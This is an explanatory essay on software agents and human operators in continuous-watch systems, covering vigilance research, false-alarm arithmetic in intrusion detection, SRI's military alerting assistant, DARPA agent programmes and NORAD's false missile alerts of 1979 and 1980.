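# Software agents on continuous watch: autonomy and safety in military and public alert systems

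## Continuous watch, software agents and the arithmetic of rare events

A continuous watch is nonstop monitoring for rare events that do more harm when the response is late. Air forces watch for missile launches, companies for intruders in their computer networks, and seismological agencies for earthquakes. The watcher used to be a person, such as a lookout at a masthead or an operator at a radar screen. Today it is often software, which commonly also selects what to report and whom to notify. In some systems, the software responds before anyone has read the message.

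Engineers call such software an agent, meaning a program that takes in information, chooses among actions and carries them out towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. The definition sets no clear minimum of complexity. A smoke detector senses smoke and sounds an alarm, but few people would call it an agent because it has only one rule and one response. A program clearly fits the definition if it monitors a server, picks which records to examine next, and chooses whether to note an oddity, wake an administrator or lock an account. An agent need not learn, so a program made entirely of hand-written rules can qualify. An agent-based architecture is a system of several agents that exchange messages, each with its own task or place. For example, one agent might run on each machine in an office network, while another collects their reports and a third chooses what reaches the security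 staff.

### From observation to action

Suppose a server logs at 03:12 that a clerk's account has opened a file of passwords. Five steps lead from that log entry to any response: sense, fuse, judge, alert and act.

Even sensing involves choices. A person or program has to decide which events the server records, how often an instrument takes a reading, or where a movable camera points. If an agent stops recording one type of event to save bandwidth, no later step can recover the missing data.

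The next step is sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one picture. The log entry might join a network record of a connection from abroad and a door record showing that the clerk left at six. Linking these reports wrongly can create a false event or hide a real one. The inputs also vary a good deal in quality. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) described an alerting assistant for small US Army units. Friendly units reported precise positions from satellite navigation, while information about the enemy came from fusion software and was highly uncertain.

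At the judging step, the system estimates whether the picture shows a real event. Intrusion detectors do this in two main ways. Signature detection compares activity with a stored list of known attacks, so it tends to miss new ones. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for that user or machine. It can catch new attacks, but a patient intruder can gradually train it to treat malicious behaviour as normal. Both methods may attach a confidence score to an alert, which is the system's estimate of how likely the alert is to be true.

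The alert is a message that an event needing attention has probably occurred. An agent may control who receives it, how loudly it sounds, and whether it appears separately or grouped with similar ones. The next step is an action, such as locking the clerk's account or, in other fields, stopping a train or firing an interceptor.

Software can act autonomously at any of these steps, though debate tends to focus on the last. A person who must approve each action may still see only the information that software has recorded, linked together, scored as suspicious and passed on.

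### Four outcomes and one threshold

Any judgement of this kind can turn out in four ways.

| | Real event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

Two rates describe how a detector performs. The detection rate is the share of real events that produce an alert. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless observations that produce one. An alert that arrives too late to be useful counts as a miss.

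Most detectors give each observation a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Intrusions score higher on average than legitimate activity, but the scores overlap, and an administrator doing clumsy repairs at night can score higher than a careful intruder. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more intrusions but also causes more false alarms. Axelsson pointed out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that a detector that flags everything has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, while one that flags nothing has rates of 0%. The usable settings lie between these two points on a curve called the receiver operating characteristic.

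Moving the threshold moves the detector along its curve, reducing one kind of error while increasing the other. Reducing both at once requires better sensors or a better way of separating the two groups of scores. The choice of threshold depends on which error has worse consequences, and the detector's own data don't measure those.

Psychologists describe human watchers with the same mathematics, which they call signal detection theory. A watcher's sensitivity is how well they can tell a signal from the background. Their criterion, which corresponds to the threshold, is how sure they have to be before reporting a signal.

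### How well people keep watch

Research on continuous watch began during the Second World War. British aircrew on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more and more blips as a flight went on. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth for help, and he built a laboratory version of the task.

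His "clock test" used a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white face, one step each second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the observer had to report it. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than about one step in a hundred was a signal. Some observers watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour rest.

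Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours, according to the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. The rest break restored performance completely. Mackworth also had some observers wait for a telephone message while they watched. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when the message came after an hour, urging them to try harder. He told another group to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a supposed danger zone. The warning made no difference, so knowing that a moment matters does not seem to be enough to improve performance.

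Later researchers repeatedly confirmed the decline, though not always its size. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and complained that none met his standards. Few had measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, and many averaged results over periods as long as 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline. With those reservations, he found that the loss was essentially complete in about 35 minutes. The loss was small for stationary signals and larger for moving ones, a difference he attributed to eye fatigue.

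Researchers still dispute why detections fall. Sensitivity may drop, the criterion may become stricter, or attention may leave the display for a while (a lapse). *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review by psychologists at Dalhousie University, traces the debate over 75 years. In 1977 Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded that studies consistently found a stricter criterion and that a loss of sensitivity was less likely. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found instead that sensitivity had fallen in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that observers in modern experiments already raise almost no false alarms. When such an observer becomes more cautious, only the hits can fall, and the standard formulas count that as a loss of sensitivity.

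The first studies to use a newer method, fitting a curve to a person's responses at many signal strengths, found all three effects. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that later studies using the same technique confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. Declining sensitivity therefore looks like the weakest of the three explanations at present, although the older evidence for it is too extensive to dismiss.

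If observers miss signals largely because they are cautious about reporting them, then the rarity of signals causes some of the misses. Craig's 1978 reanalysis of 30 studies found that observers start out expecting too many signals, then report fewer to match the number they actually meet. The National Academies likewise report that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are less frequent. Mackworth's observers saw a skip about every two minutes, whereas a missile-warning crew may never see an attack in their careers. No experiment covers that gap, but the known trend suggests that performance would be worse at the lower rate.

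Adams and his associates, however, found little or no decline over several hours when people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once. Those observers still missed many signals throughout.

### Why designers turn to agents

Software does not get bored, and it applies the same test to the millionth record as to the first. This is probably its clearest advantage over a person on a watch that runs all night and all year. It can still crash or keep applying an outdated test, but long shifts don't cause either fault.

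Another reason is the volume of data. Axelsson's example is a small office with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It could still generate about a million audit records a day, more than anyone could read. Wilkins and colleagues make the same point about cheap sensors and fast networks on a battlefield, and add that some situations there require a response within a few seconds. Their Army problem also involved hundreds of people, robots and vehicles spread over a wide area, all following a shared plan too complicated for one commander to check by eye against every incoming report.

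Several agents suit work spread over many places better than one large program does. An agent beside each sensor can filter readings and send on only what matters, which saves bandwidth. It can also keep working after a link to headquarters fails. The network under the Army assistant let any node serve the others, so the remaining machines could still communicate if one was lost. But an isolated agent has fewer reports to work from, and nobody at headquarters can correct it until the link returns. Wilkins and colleagues accepted that poor communications would degrade the monitoring. They left the commander to allow for missing reports, and suggested that the assistant could at least warn when reports stopped arriving.

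The vigilance problem remains when software takes over the watch. The National Academies observe that automation turns an active controller into a supervisor, and that the same weaknesses return when the equipment malfunctions or something unusual happens. The supervisor now has to watch for the software's mistakes, which, if the software is good, may be rarer than the events it was meant to detect.

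### How many alerts are true

People easily confuse a detector's accuracy with the trustworthiness of its alerts. Axelsson illustrates the difference with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the true positives. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of neglecting the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the observations made.

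Let *p* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Out of *N* observations, *N* × *p* are real events, and *N* × *p* × *d* of them produce alerts. The other *N* × (1 − *p*) observations are harmless, and they produce *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* false alarms. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels *N* and leaves Bayes' theorem:

**share of alerts that are true = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)**

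Take a system that makes a million observations a day, ten of which are real events. It detects 99% of real events and gives a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless observations. Those figures sound excellent. They yield about 10 true alerts a day and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in a hundred is true. Perfect detection would hardly help, since it would add one true alert every ten days. Reducing the false-alarm rate changes the result a great deal:

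| False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10 | about 1 | 91% |

A much rarer event requires a far lower false-alarm rate. If the same system looks for something that happens once in ten years, it makes 3.65 billion observations in that time. A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would produce about 36,500 false alerts for a single real event, and even a rate of one in a billion would produce three or four.

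Axelsson applied the formula to the small office. He assumed two intrusions a day, each touching ten audit records, and grouped the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, there are two true alerts and one false one each day, so 66% are true. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share is 58%. At one false alarm per thousand events it is about 2%, even if the system misses nothing. (Silence, by contrast, is very reliable: almost every event without an alert really is harmless, simply because almost every event is.)

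He then compared this requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Several systems had rates ten to a thousand times the maximum allowed, at which only between one alert in ten and one in a thousand would be true. The best signature detectors came close to meeting the requirement, but one of those results came from an evaluation on simulated traffic, in which detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new.

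The argument is weakest in its inputs. Axelsson conceded that his base rate was an assumption, and the choice of ten records as the unit also affects the result. An intruder who poses as a legitimate user for a week leaves traces in many records, which gives a detector many chances to catch the intrusion. Different assumptions would change the percentages, but they would have to be very different to make a detector that is wrong once in a thousand events useful. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more records without attracting proportionally more intruders.

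It is also unclear how many false alarms people will tolerate. When Axelsson wrote, no one had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He inferred from them that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half of its alarms were false. Hospitals seem to tolerate far more. Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false, though they thought such a rate would make a monitor useless in fast-paced operations. Some of the difference is presumably due to the time needed to check an alarm, since a nurse can look at the child, while a security officer may need an hour with the logs.

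Requiring two detectors to agree can lower the false-alarm rate. If each is wrong on one harmless observation in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on one in a million. Each still catches 99% of real events, so the pair catches about 98%. In the worked example, that leaves roughly ten true alerts and one false alert a day. These figures assume that the errors are unrelated, but two programs that read the same faulty sensor will be wrong at the same moment. It is also difficult to show by test that a system achieves a rate of one false alarm in a million, because a tester needs several million harmless observations to see even a few false alarms.

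### Where the person stands

Three phrases describe how a person supervises a system that can act, and the clerk's account illustrates each. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, so the agent proposes to lock the account and waits for the administrator to click. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The agent starts a 60-second countdown on the administrator's screen and locks the account unless she cancels. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. The agent locks the account at 03:12, and the administrator reads about it later that morning.

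Each label applies to a particular step, so one system can carry several at once. Software may sense, fuse and judge with nobody watching and still need permission to act. A label can also overstate human control. A system labelled "on the loop" is out of the loop in practice if the countdown lasts two seconds or the administrator is away.

The false-alarm rate strongly affects which arrangement can work. In the example with 1,000 false alerts a day, an administrator in the loop would receive a request about every 86 seconds. Almost all of them would deserve a refusal, and she would soon refuse by reflex, even when the threat was real. On the loop, she would have to cancel 1,000 mistaken lockouts a day in time, and out of the loop they would all go ahead. If the agent is very accurate, a person in the loop gets used to approving its proposals because they are nearly always right. This is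 automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it is relevant to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. A supervisor on the loop has to watch for rare errors, much like the task in Mackworth's clock test. None of the three arrangements catches a threat the agent misses, because the person has nothing to approve or stop.

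## SRI's Execution Assistants: deciding which alerts a person sees

SRI International, a research institute in California, built an early military alerting program with money from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Office of Naval Research. Its Execution Assistant follows a plan while people or robots carry it out, and alerts the person in charge when events threaten the plan or somebody's life. A 2003 paper by Wilkins and colleagues describes it in enough detail to trace how a report becomes an alert or fails to.

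### Soldiers and robots

In the Army version, each commander has their own copy of the assistant. A battalion commander's copy covers 400 to 600 soldiers and vehicles, a company commander's about 100 and a platoon leader's about 30. A network called SAIM (Situation Awareness and Information Management) distributes the soldiers' and vehicles' positions, determined by satellite, and the fused tracks of enemy forces. Each assistant has to handle a dozen or more of these reports a second.

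SRI limited this version almost entirely to alerting. Officers were unwilling to let a machine make decisions, and Wilkins and colleagues thought software should be proven robust before it had any power over life and death. They hoped useful alerts would build trust first.

In the other setting, a handful of ground and air robots search an area and pursue intruders. SRI adapted the Army code for them in about one person-week. The robots' assistant alerts a human supervisor and also sends information to the software that steers each robot.

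### From report to alert

Each Army assistant contains four smaller agents. The Plan Initializer loads the plan and sets up the checks it requires. The Watchman reads the network traffic and discards reports that are irrelevant to this commander or show no significant change. The EA Manager compares the remaining reports with the plan and issues alerts. SimFlex carries out the few steps that software can perform, such as updating the chain of command after a reorganisation.

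Comparing a report with a plan is hard because a unit's location and its arrival are both difficult to define. Suppose a squad of ten must reach Objective Golf at 07:00. Averaging its members' positions can give a misleading location. If they are following a road round a long bend, the average may fall where nobody is standing, and one stranded soldier with a working transmitter pulls it away from the rest. The meaning of "reached" also depends on the task, since one soldier at Golf may be enough to observe a valley but not to attack it. The designers therefore wrote separate checks for different kinds of mission, drawing on Army field manuals and expert advice. They listed 62 kinds and implemented 37. The checks cover only time and place, because SAIM supplied no other data on a mission's progress. If a company arrived on time after losing half its soldiers, the assistant would not warn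 that the losses endangered the mission.

Wilkins and colleagues sorted the alerts that any plan-monitoring program might give into eight categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Plan constraint violated | A unit is late or out of position |
| Policy constraint violated | Friendly units endanger each other, or a robot's battery runs low |
| New opportunity detected | An unexpected target appears |
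| Adversarial activity detected | A unit makes first contact with the enemy |
| Constraint violation, opportunity or adversarial activity projected | A robot is falling so far behind that it will miss a deadline |
| Contingency plan suggested | Enemy vehicles reach a point for which the plan has a prepared response |
| System problem detected | Sensor data stop arriving |
| Reporting requirement triggered | A robot sees a fire after receiving orders to report any fire |

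The Army version can issue 13 specific types of alert, most of which come from checks on time and location. The alerts depend on the unit's plan. At about 08:05 in one simulated battle, a platoon had strayed outside its assigned area while an enemy force approached from the north. The battalion's and company's assistants both warned that the platoon was at risk of exchanging fire with a friendly unit. Only the battalion's assistant reported that enemy vehicles had reached a decision point and triggered a prepared attack, because the company's plan did not contain that attack.

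### What an alert is worth

Commanders would soon ignore an assistant that reported every deviation. Wilkins and colleagues therefore distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert. Information is valuable if it helps the user make a decision. The value of an alert also depends on how much interrupting the user at that moment would help or hinder them. A minor delay may be worth knowing about but not worth mentioning in the middle of a firefight. An old fact has little value as information, but a reminder of it may be very valuable if the commander is about to make a decision that depends on it and seems to have forgotten it.

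SRI worked with military experts to hand-write rules that determine whether to issue an alert and which of four priorities to give it. The highest, "flash", is generally for threats to life, such as first contact with the enemy. Lower priorities are for threats to the plan. SRI did not use decision theory's formulas for the value of information because they require a finite list of options with a known payoff for each, and nobody can write such a list for a battle. An officer might, for instance, care how the international press will report an action, and the program contains nothing about the press.

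The inputs to such rules include the plan, the age, source and uncertainty of a report, and what the user already knows. Ideally, they would also include how busy the user is. The program can't observe what the commander knows or how busy they are, so it relies mainly on its record of past alerts. By default, it treats the commander as aware of anything it reported in the last 12 minutes.

### When one problem keeps getting worse

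The assistant uses the same history to limit repetition. A late unit usually gets later, and an approaching enemy gets closer, so a simple rule would produce a new alert with every report. The assistant blocks further alerts of the same type about the same object for 90 seconds if they concern the enemy and for 120 seconds if they concern friendly forces. A unit first counts as late after 30 seconds and as out of position at 150 metres. To trigger another alert, the deviation must also pass the next in a series of larger thresholds or reach a set ratio to the earlier deviation. These later alerts generally have a lower priority. Users or the plan can change these settings. For a tightly coordinated mission, the 30 seconds might be reduced to 10.

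Enemy tracks are so numerous before and during a battle that the assistant has a separate rule for them. For each friendly unit, it keeps a "threat envelope", a list of the tracks close enough to endanger that unit. It issues an alert only when the force in the envelope becomes significantly stronger or the nearest track gets significantly closer. The assistant can also combine related alerts about several subordinate units into one alert about their parent unit.

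Friendly fire was the other difficult case, because friendly units are often within range of one another. The assistant normally warns only if one unit has crossed into another's area and is within weapons range. It can't detect the danger from a unit that stays inside its own area but faces the wrong way, and Wilkins and colleagues left that problem for future work. If a user requests fire on a target near friendly troops, the assistant asks for confirmation and then warns the troops.

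These measures make the alerts easier to tolerate, but they rely on the commander having noticed the earlier ones. The history records only that the program issued a warning. If the commander missed it while talking on the radio, the program still suppresses further friendly-fire alerts about that unit for two minutes. A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h covers a kilometre in that time.

### What the robots change by themselves

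Each robot's assistant sends alerts to the robot's control software as well as to the human supervisor. If a robot on patrol sees an intruder, for example, the alert causes the control software to adopt pursuit as a new goal without anyone's approval, under a policy or plan step that someone wrote beforehand. The robot follows the intruder, searches if it loses sight of them, and recalculates its route twice a second. If the search becomes aimless and the chance of finding the intruder is falling, another alert makes the software abandon the chase and resume the patrol. The robots can also delegate tasks to one another.

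When a robot loses sight of its target, the control software needs the alert immediately so that it can turn the robot or adjust a sensor. The assistant waits for a set interval before telling the supervisor, because the robot may find the target again within moments. It also allows for harmless pauses, such as when a robot stops while its positioning equipment looks for satellites. A simple rule would report that robot as stuck.

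The supervisor can intervene, so there is a human on the loop. But the designers expected that robots would sometimes have little chance to communicate with the supervisor during a mission. While the link is down, a robot can switch from patrol to pursuit and nobody can stop it.

### How SRI judged the alerts

SRI tested the Army version on two scenarios in a detailed military simulator, one lasting 13.5 hours and the other 20 minutes. Only the last 90 minutes of the longer scenario had realistic data. The first 12 hours consisted of a script with a few dozen tracks and reports. In the final 90 minutes, the Watchman received more than 45,000 events and passed 13,000 of them to the EA Manager. A typical run produced these alerts:

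| Assistant | Period | Alerts | Flash alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 13.5 hours | 78 | 26 |
| Company | 1.5 hours | 36 | 14 |
| Platoon | 1.5 hours | 7 | 2 |

All but five of the battalion's alerts came in the last 90 minutes, when they averaged one every 74 seconds. Users required alerts within five seconds of the assistant receiving a new fact, and it issued them within two.

SRI's staff and outside military experts then reviewed the alerts from the longer scenario and judged fewer than 10% of them too low in value to issue. None of these were flash alerts. The main outside evaluators were Kenneth Sharpe of the defence contractor SAIC and Richard Diehl of the Institute for Defense Analyses. Wilkins and colleagues also thank both men as their primary collaborators, so the evaluation was not independent of the project.

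The 10% figure is encouraging, but it counts unwanted alerts, which could be true and merely too trivial to mention, whereas the 86% from the children's intensive care unit counted false alarms. The scenario was also so full of real threats that most alerts would concern something real even if the detector were mediocre. The simulation included very little of the long, quiet watching in which false alarms accumulate.

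The most serious omission from the 10% figure is the alerts that the assistant wrongly withheld. The figure is a share of the alerts that appeared, so a rule that suppressed a vital warning would not have worsened it. Wilkins and colleagues report that "all important situations were alerted", in the judgement of SRI and its experts, and say that they deliberately preferred extra alerts to missed ones. But they give no count of suppressed alerts and no separate list of dangers to check the output against. The team could have used the simulator to script a hundred known dangers and count how many produced a timely alert, or asked the experts to examine a sample of what the program had held back. For software that watches for missile threats, such as the Pentagon now plans for its Agent Network, a count of missed dangers would matter far more than the number of unwanted messages.

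The team compared assistants at different levels of command and found that they detected the same threat at the same time when it was relevant to their plans. This is good evidence that the software was consistent, but little evidence that the threats were real, because every assistant used the same fused tracks. The team did not measure how commanders performed with and without the assistant. Wilkins and colleagues acknowledge that they had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would impair a user's performance or lead the user to switch the assistant off.

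SRI evaluated the robot version less formally, running it in simulation, then with two real robots hunting two others, and then with real and simulated vehicles together. Wilkins and colleagues again concluded that it had reported all the important situations, but they gave no percentage of unwanted alerts. It most clearly helped people find faults. If a robot stopped reporting its state, the supervisor received an alert after five seconds by default. Without an alert, people took considerably longer to notice.

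SRI later used the same monitoring framework for Air Force transport flights. *Airlift Mission Monitoring and Dynamic Rescheduling* (Wilkins, Smith and colleagues, 2008) describes a prototype for flight managers, who had too much to monitor and whose fixes for one mission often harmed another.

### Other defence agents of the period

Elsewhere, claims for military agents were much further ahead of the tests. DARPA's largest effort to manage such agents was its Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS) programme. In *Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS) & DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML)*, its manager, Hendler (2000), promised agents that would gather information, monitor missions and act on a user's behalf, but he also warned that no adequate method existed to stop a large mixture of agents from clogging networks or shutting systems down. In *The DARPA Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS)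 Program*, Schmorrow (2002) predicted that agents would free military personnel from simple tasks and become more important as the forces shrank.

The programme's main product was the CoABS Grid, software through which agents built by different organisations could find and message one another. *CoABS Grid Scalability Experiments* (Kahn and Della Torre Cicalese, 2003) measured how long agents took to register and to look one another up. With up to 10,000 agents, lookup did not slow down and registration slowed only slightly. A Navy laboratory trial, which Schmorrow called highly successful in *Control of Agent Based Systems Key Transitions* (2002), also focused on scale and on whether different systems could work together. Both were useful tests of the infrastructure, but neither tested whether an agent's reports were correct or worth a person's attention.

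CoABS also supported a series of demonstrations with an international coalition, set in an invented African country called Binni. In *Coalition Agents Experiment*, Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues (2002) hoped to show that agents could quickly join incompatible military systems together. They connected two real planning tools, one for air operations and one for cargo flights, to agents that supplied data. They also saw a danger in agents that "operate independently without constant human supervision", since faulty or malicious ones could severely damage an operation. To guard against this, they enforced policies from outside the agents. A policy might require every message to be encrypted, or prevent an agent from belonging to the American and British groups at once.

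Such limits can contain a misbehaving agent, but they don't show whether a properly encrypted message is true. In the Binni story, for example, one country supplied misinformation to shift the area that the coalition planned to clear by fire, so that the opposing armies could meet.

Electric Elves, an office system at the University of Southern California, had the longest run of everyday use. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes how each user had an agent that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals. The agents worked around the clock for months and made many thousands of decisions about whether to act or hand control to a person. Users sometimes wanted to make that choice themselves, so the researchers added constraints that let them forbid or require an action. A wrong lunch order does little harm, and this experience is weak evidence of how well such agents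 would handle rare emergencies.

The US Army, meanwhile, was considering agents for its Future Combat Systems, a planned network of vehicles, sensors and weapons. Potok, Phillips and colleagues (2002) assessed the idea for Oak Ridge and Sandia National Laboratories in *Suitability of Agent Technology for Military Command and Control*, and based their case largely on how agents communicate. In the usual software of the time, one program called another and waited for an answer, so a broken connection could make the exchange fail. Agents could instead post messages to a shared "blackboard", and others could collect them when they were able to connect. The researchers expected this to help with scale, mobility and security, and judged agents the best technology for the job, "perhaps the only" one.

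Potok and colleagues acknowledged that their study was a "paper analysis". No existing agent system approached the size of the Army's project, and they recommended experiments to test the theoretical advantages of agents. They rated the maturity of several systems from published descriptions alone. Two received the highest rating, for proven use in real operations. One searched military databases over poor connections, and the other, which Potok had led, organised documents for intelligence analysts. A third had helped with missile defence during a Navy exercise, but its performance with many more sensors was unknown. They also found that agents offered no special advantage in sensor fusion or decision support, and an alerting system depends heavily on both.

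### The Smart FOB design

A decade later, a US Navy officer proposed using agents to guard a forward operating base (FOB), a military outpost in or near hostile territory. *The Systems Engineering Design of a Smart Forward Operating Base Surveillance System* (Craft, 2013), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes a system that combines cameras, microphones and radio receivers on the perimeter with a swarm of camera-carrying drones. The software would detect features in the raw signals, identify them by comparing them with rules, predict what a sequence of them was leading to, and react. It might raise an alarm, send the drones for a closer look or recommend a response. Alerts would go to an operator inside the base and automatically to headquarters.

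Craft expected this to require fewer people, spare soldiers dangerous foot patrols and speed up reactions. The system could watch "autonomously, indefinitely, and accurately", unlike guards, whose attention span is limited. The thesis tested none of these benefits. It specifies functions, connections and suitable equipment, and leaves the prototype, trials and fielding to later work. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the behaviour software that the whole design depends on.

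The system Craft describes also has no equivalent of SRI's value of an alert. Loitering, lying prone and driving towards the base all count as abnormal behaviour that needs the operator's attention. If a face matches nothing in the database, the operator must decide whether the person is a threat, and soldiers go out to investigate. Suppose 200 people pass the base each day and half of their faces are in the database. On the first day, soldiers would have to check 100 strangers, on foot or by vehicle, in the area the system was meant to keep them out of. The number should fall as the operator adds faces, but Craft doesn't estimate how quickly.

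## NORAD's false missile alerts of 1979 and 1980

By 1979, the officers who watched for a missile attack on North America had a routine, missing from Craft's base design, for sorting large numbers of doubtful alerts. Computers gathered and distributed the warnings, and people judged what they meant. On four days between November 1979 and June 1980, the computers displayed false warnings of mass attacks. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the June alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) also describes the whole warning chain, from the sensors to the President.

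### From satellites to command posts

Satellites first looked for the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor and compared it with recorded signatures of Soviet missiles. Radars would then detect the missile itself. PAVE PAWS radars covered the seas off the east and west coasts and would detect a submarine's missile within minutes of launch. The radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to reach its target, and a submarine's missile took less.

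An infrared satellite and a radar respond to different physical effects, so something that causes a false alarm in one will seldom cause one in the other. In October 1960, before the satellites existed, a BMEWS radar in Greenland generated an attack report from echoes off the moon, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The moon has no burning motor, so an infrared satellite would not have confirmed that report. Checking one type of sensor against another is called independent confirmation, or dual phenomenology among missile-warning staff. Hart and Goldwater considered it a fundamental part of the design. It takes time, however, because a radar can't confirm a launch until the missile comes into view.

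The data came together at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The three other main command posts were the Strategic Air Command (SAC) headquarters in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS sent data directly to all four posts. The other radars sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and sent the results to the other three posts. An officer at SAC therefore saw submarine launches on two displays, one fed by the sensors and one by NORAD, but depended on NORAD for anything BMEWS had detected.

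### Three levels of conference

When a sensor detected a launch, or something resembling one, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If he thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began measures to help the forces survive. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would include the President.

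| Conferences | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Hart and Goldwater attributed every routine conference to a physical event picked up by a sensor or to a change in the sensors' set-up. Faults in computers and communications equipment were a separate source of false alerts. NORAD spokesmen thought these happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

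There were 3,850 display conferences over the 18 months, about seven a day. Of these, 147 concerned a possible threat, and only four threat assessment conferences followed. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so people had to weed out the many false alarms afterwards.

Two of those four began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine's missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. At four in the morning, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system when only four or five minutes remained. The Pentagon duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski and the Defense Secretary into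 the call, but he held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

The object was a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Odom recalled that another radar had reported a high-confidence track a few weeks earlier. That track was also accurate, but it was of a piece of space debris. A high confidence score can thus reflect an accurate track without showing that the object is a missile.

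The alert of 15 March 1980 involved real missiles. Soviet forces fired four from submarines near the Kuril Islands as part of their training, and the possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness, and the President's airborne command post began to taxi. According to a White House memo in the National Security Archive's collection, the conference ended after five minutes, once the staff had determined that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

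*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. This is probably a mistake, because Odom wrote that day, in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that the alarm had stayed below that level. The auditors also mistakenly blamed the March alert on the radar that had caused the October one.

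### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack. On 9 November 1979, the simulated data entered the live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what followed in a memo to President Carter, attached to Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within 60 seconds, officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The satellites and radars were working normally but showed no launches. Brown wrote that the conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical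 Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment.

Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, without the President or the Defense Secretary on board. The State Department told NATO allies in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) that the fighters had launched because of an earlier alert. The political scientist Scott Sagan later concluded that there had been no such alert.

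Accounts also differ on whether US nuclear forces went on higher alert. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any US nuclear force. Brown's account is probably the better evidence because he gave it in a secret memo within two weeks of the event, although his department had an interest in that answer.

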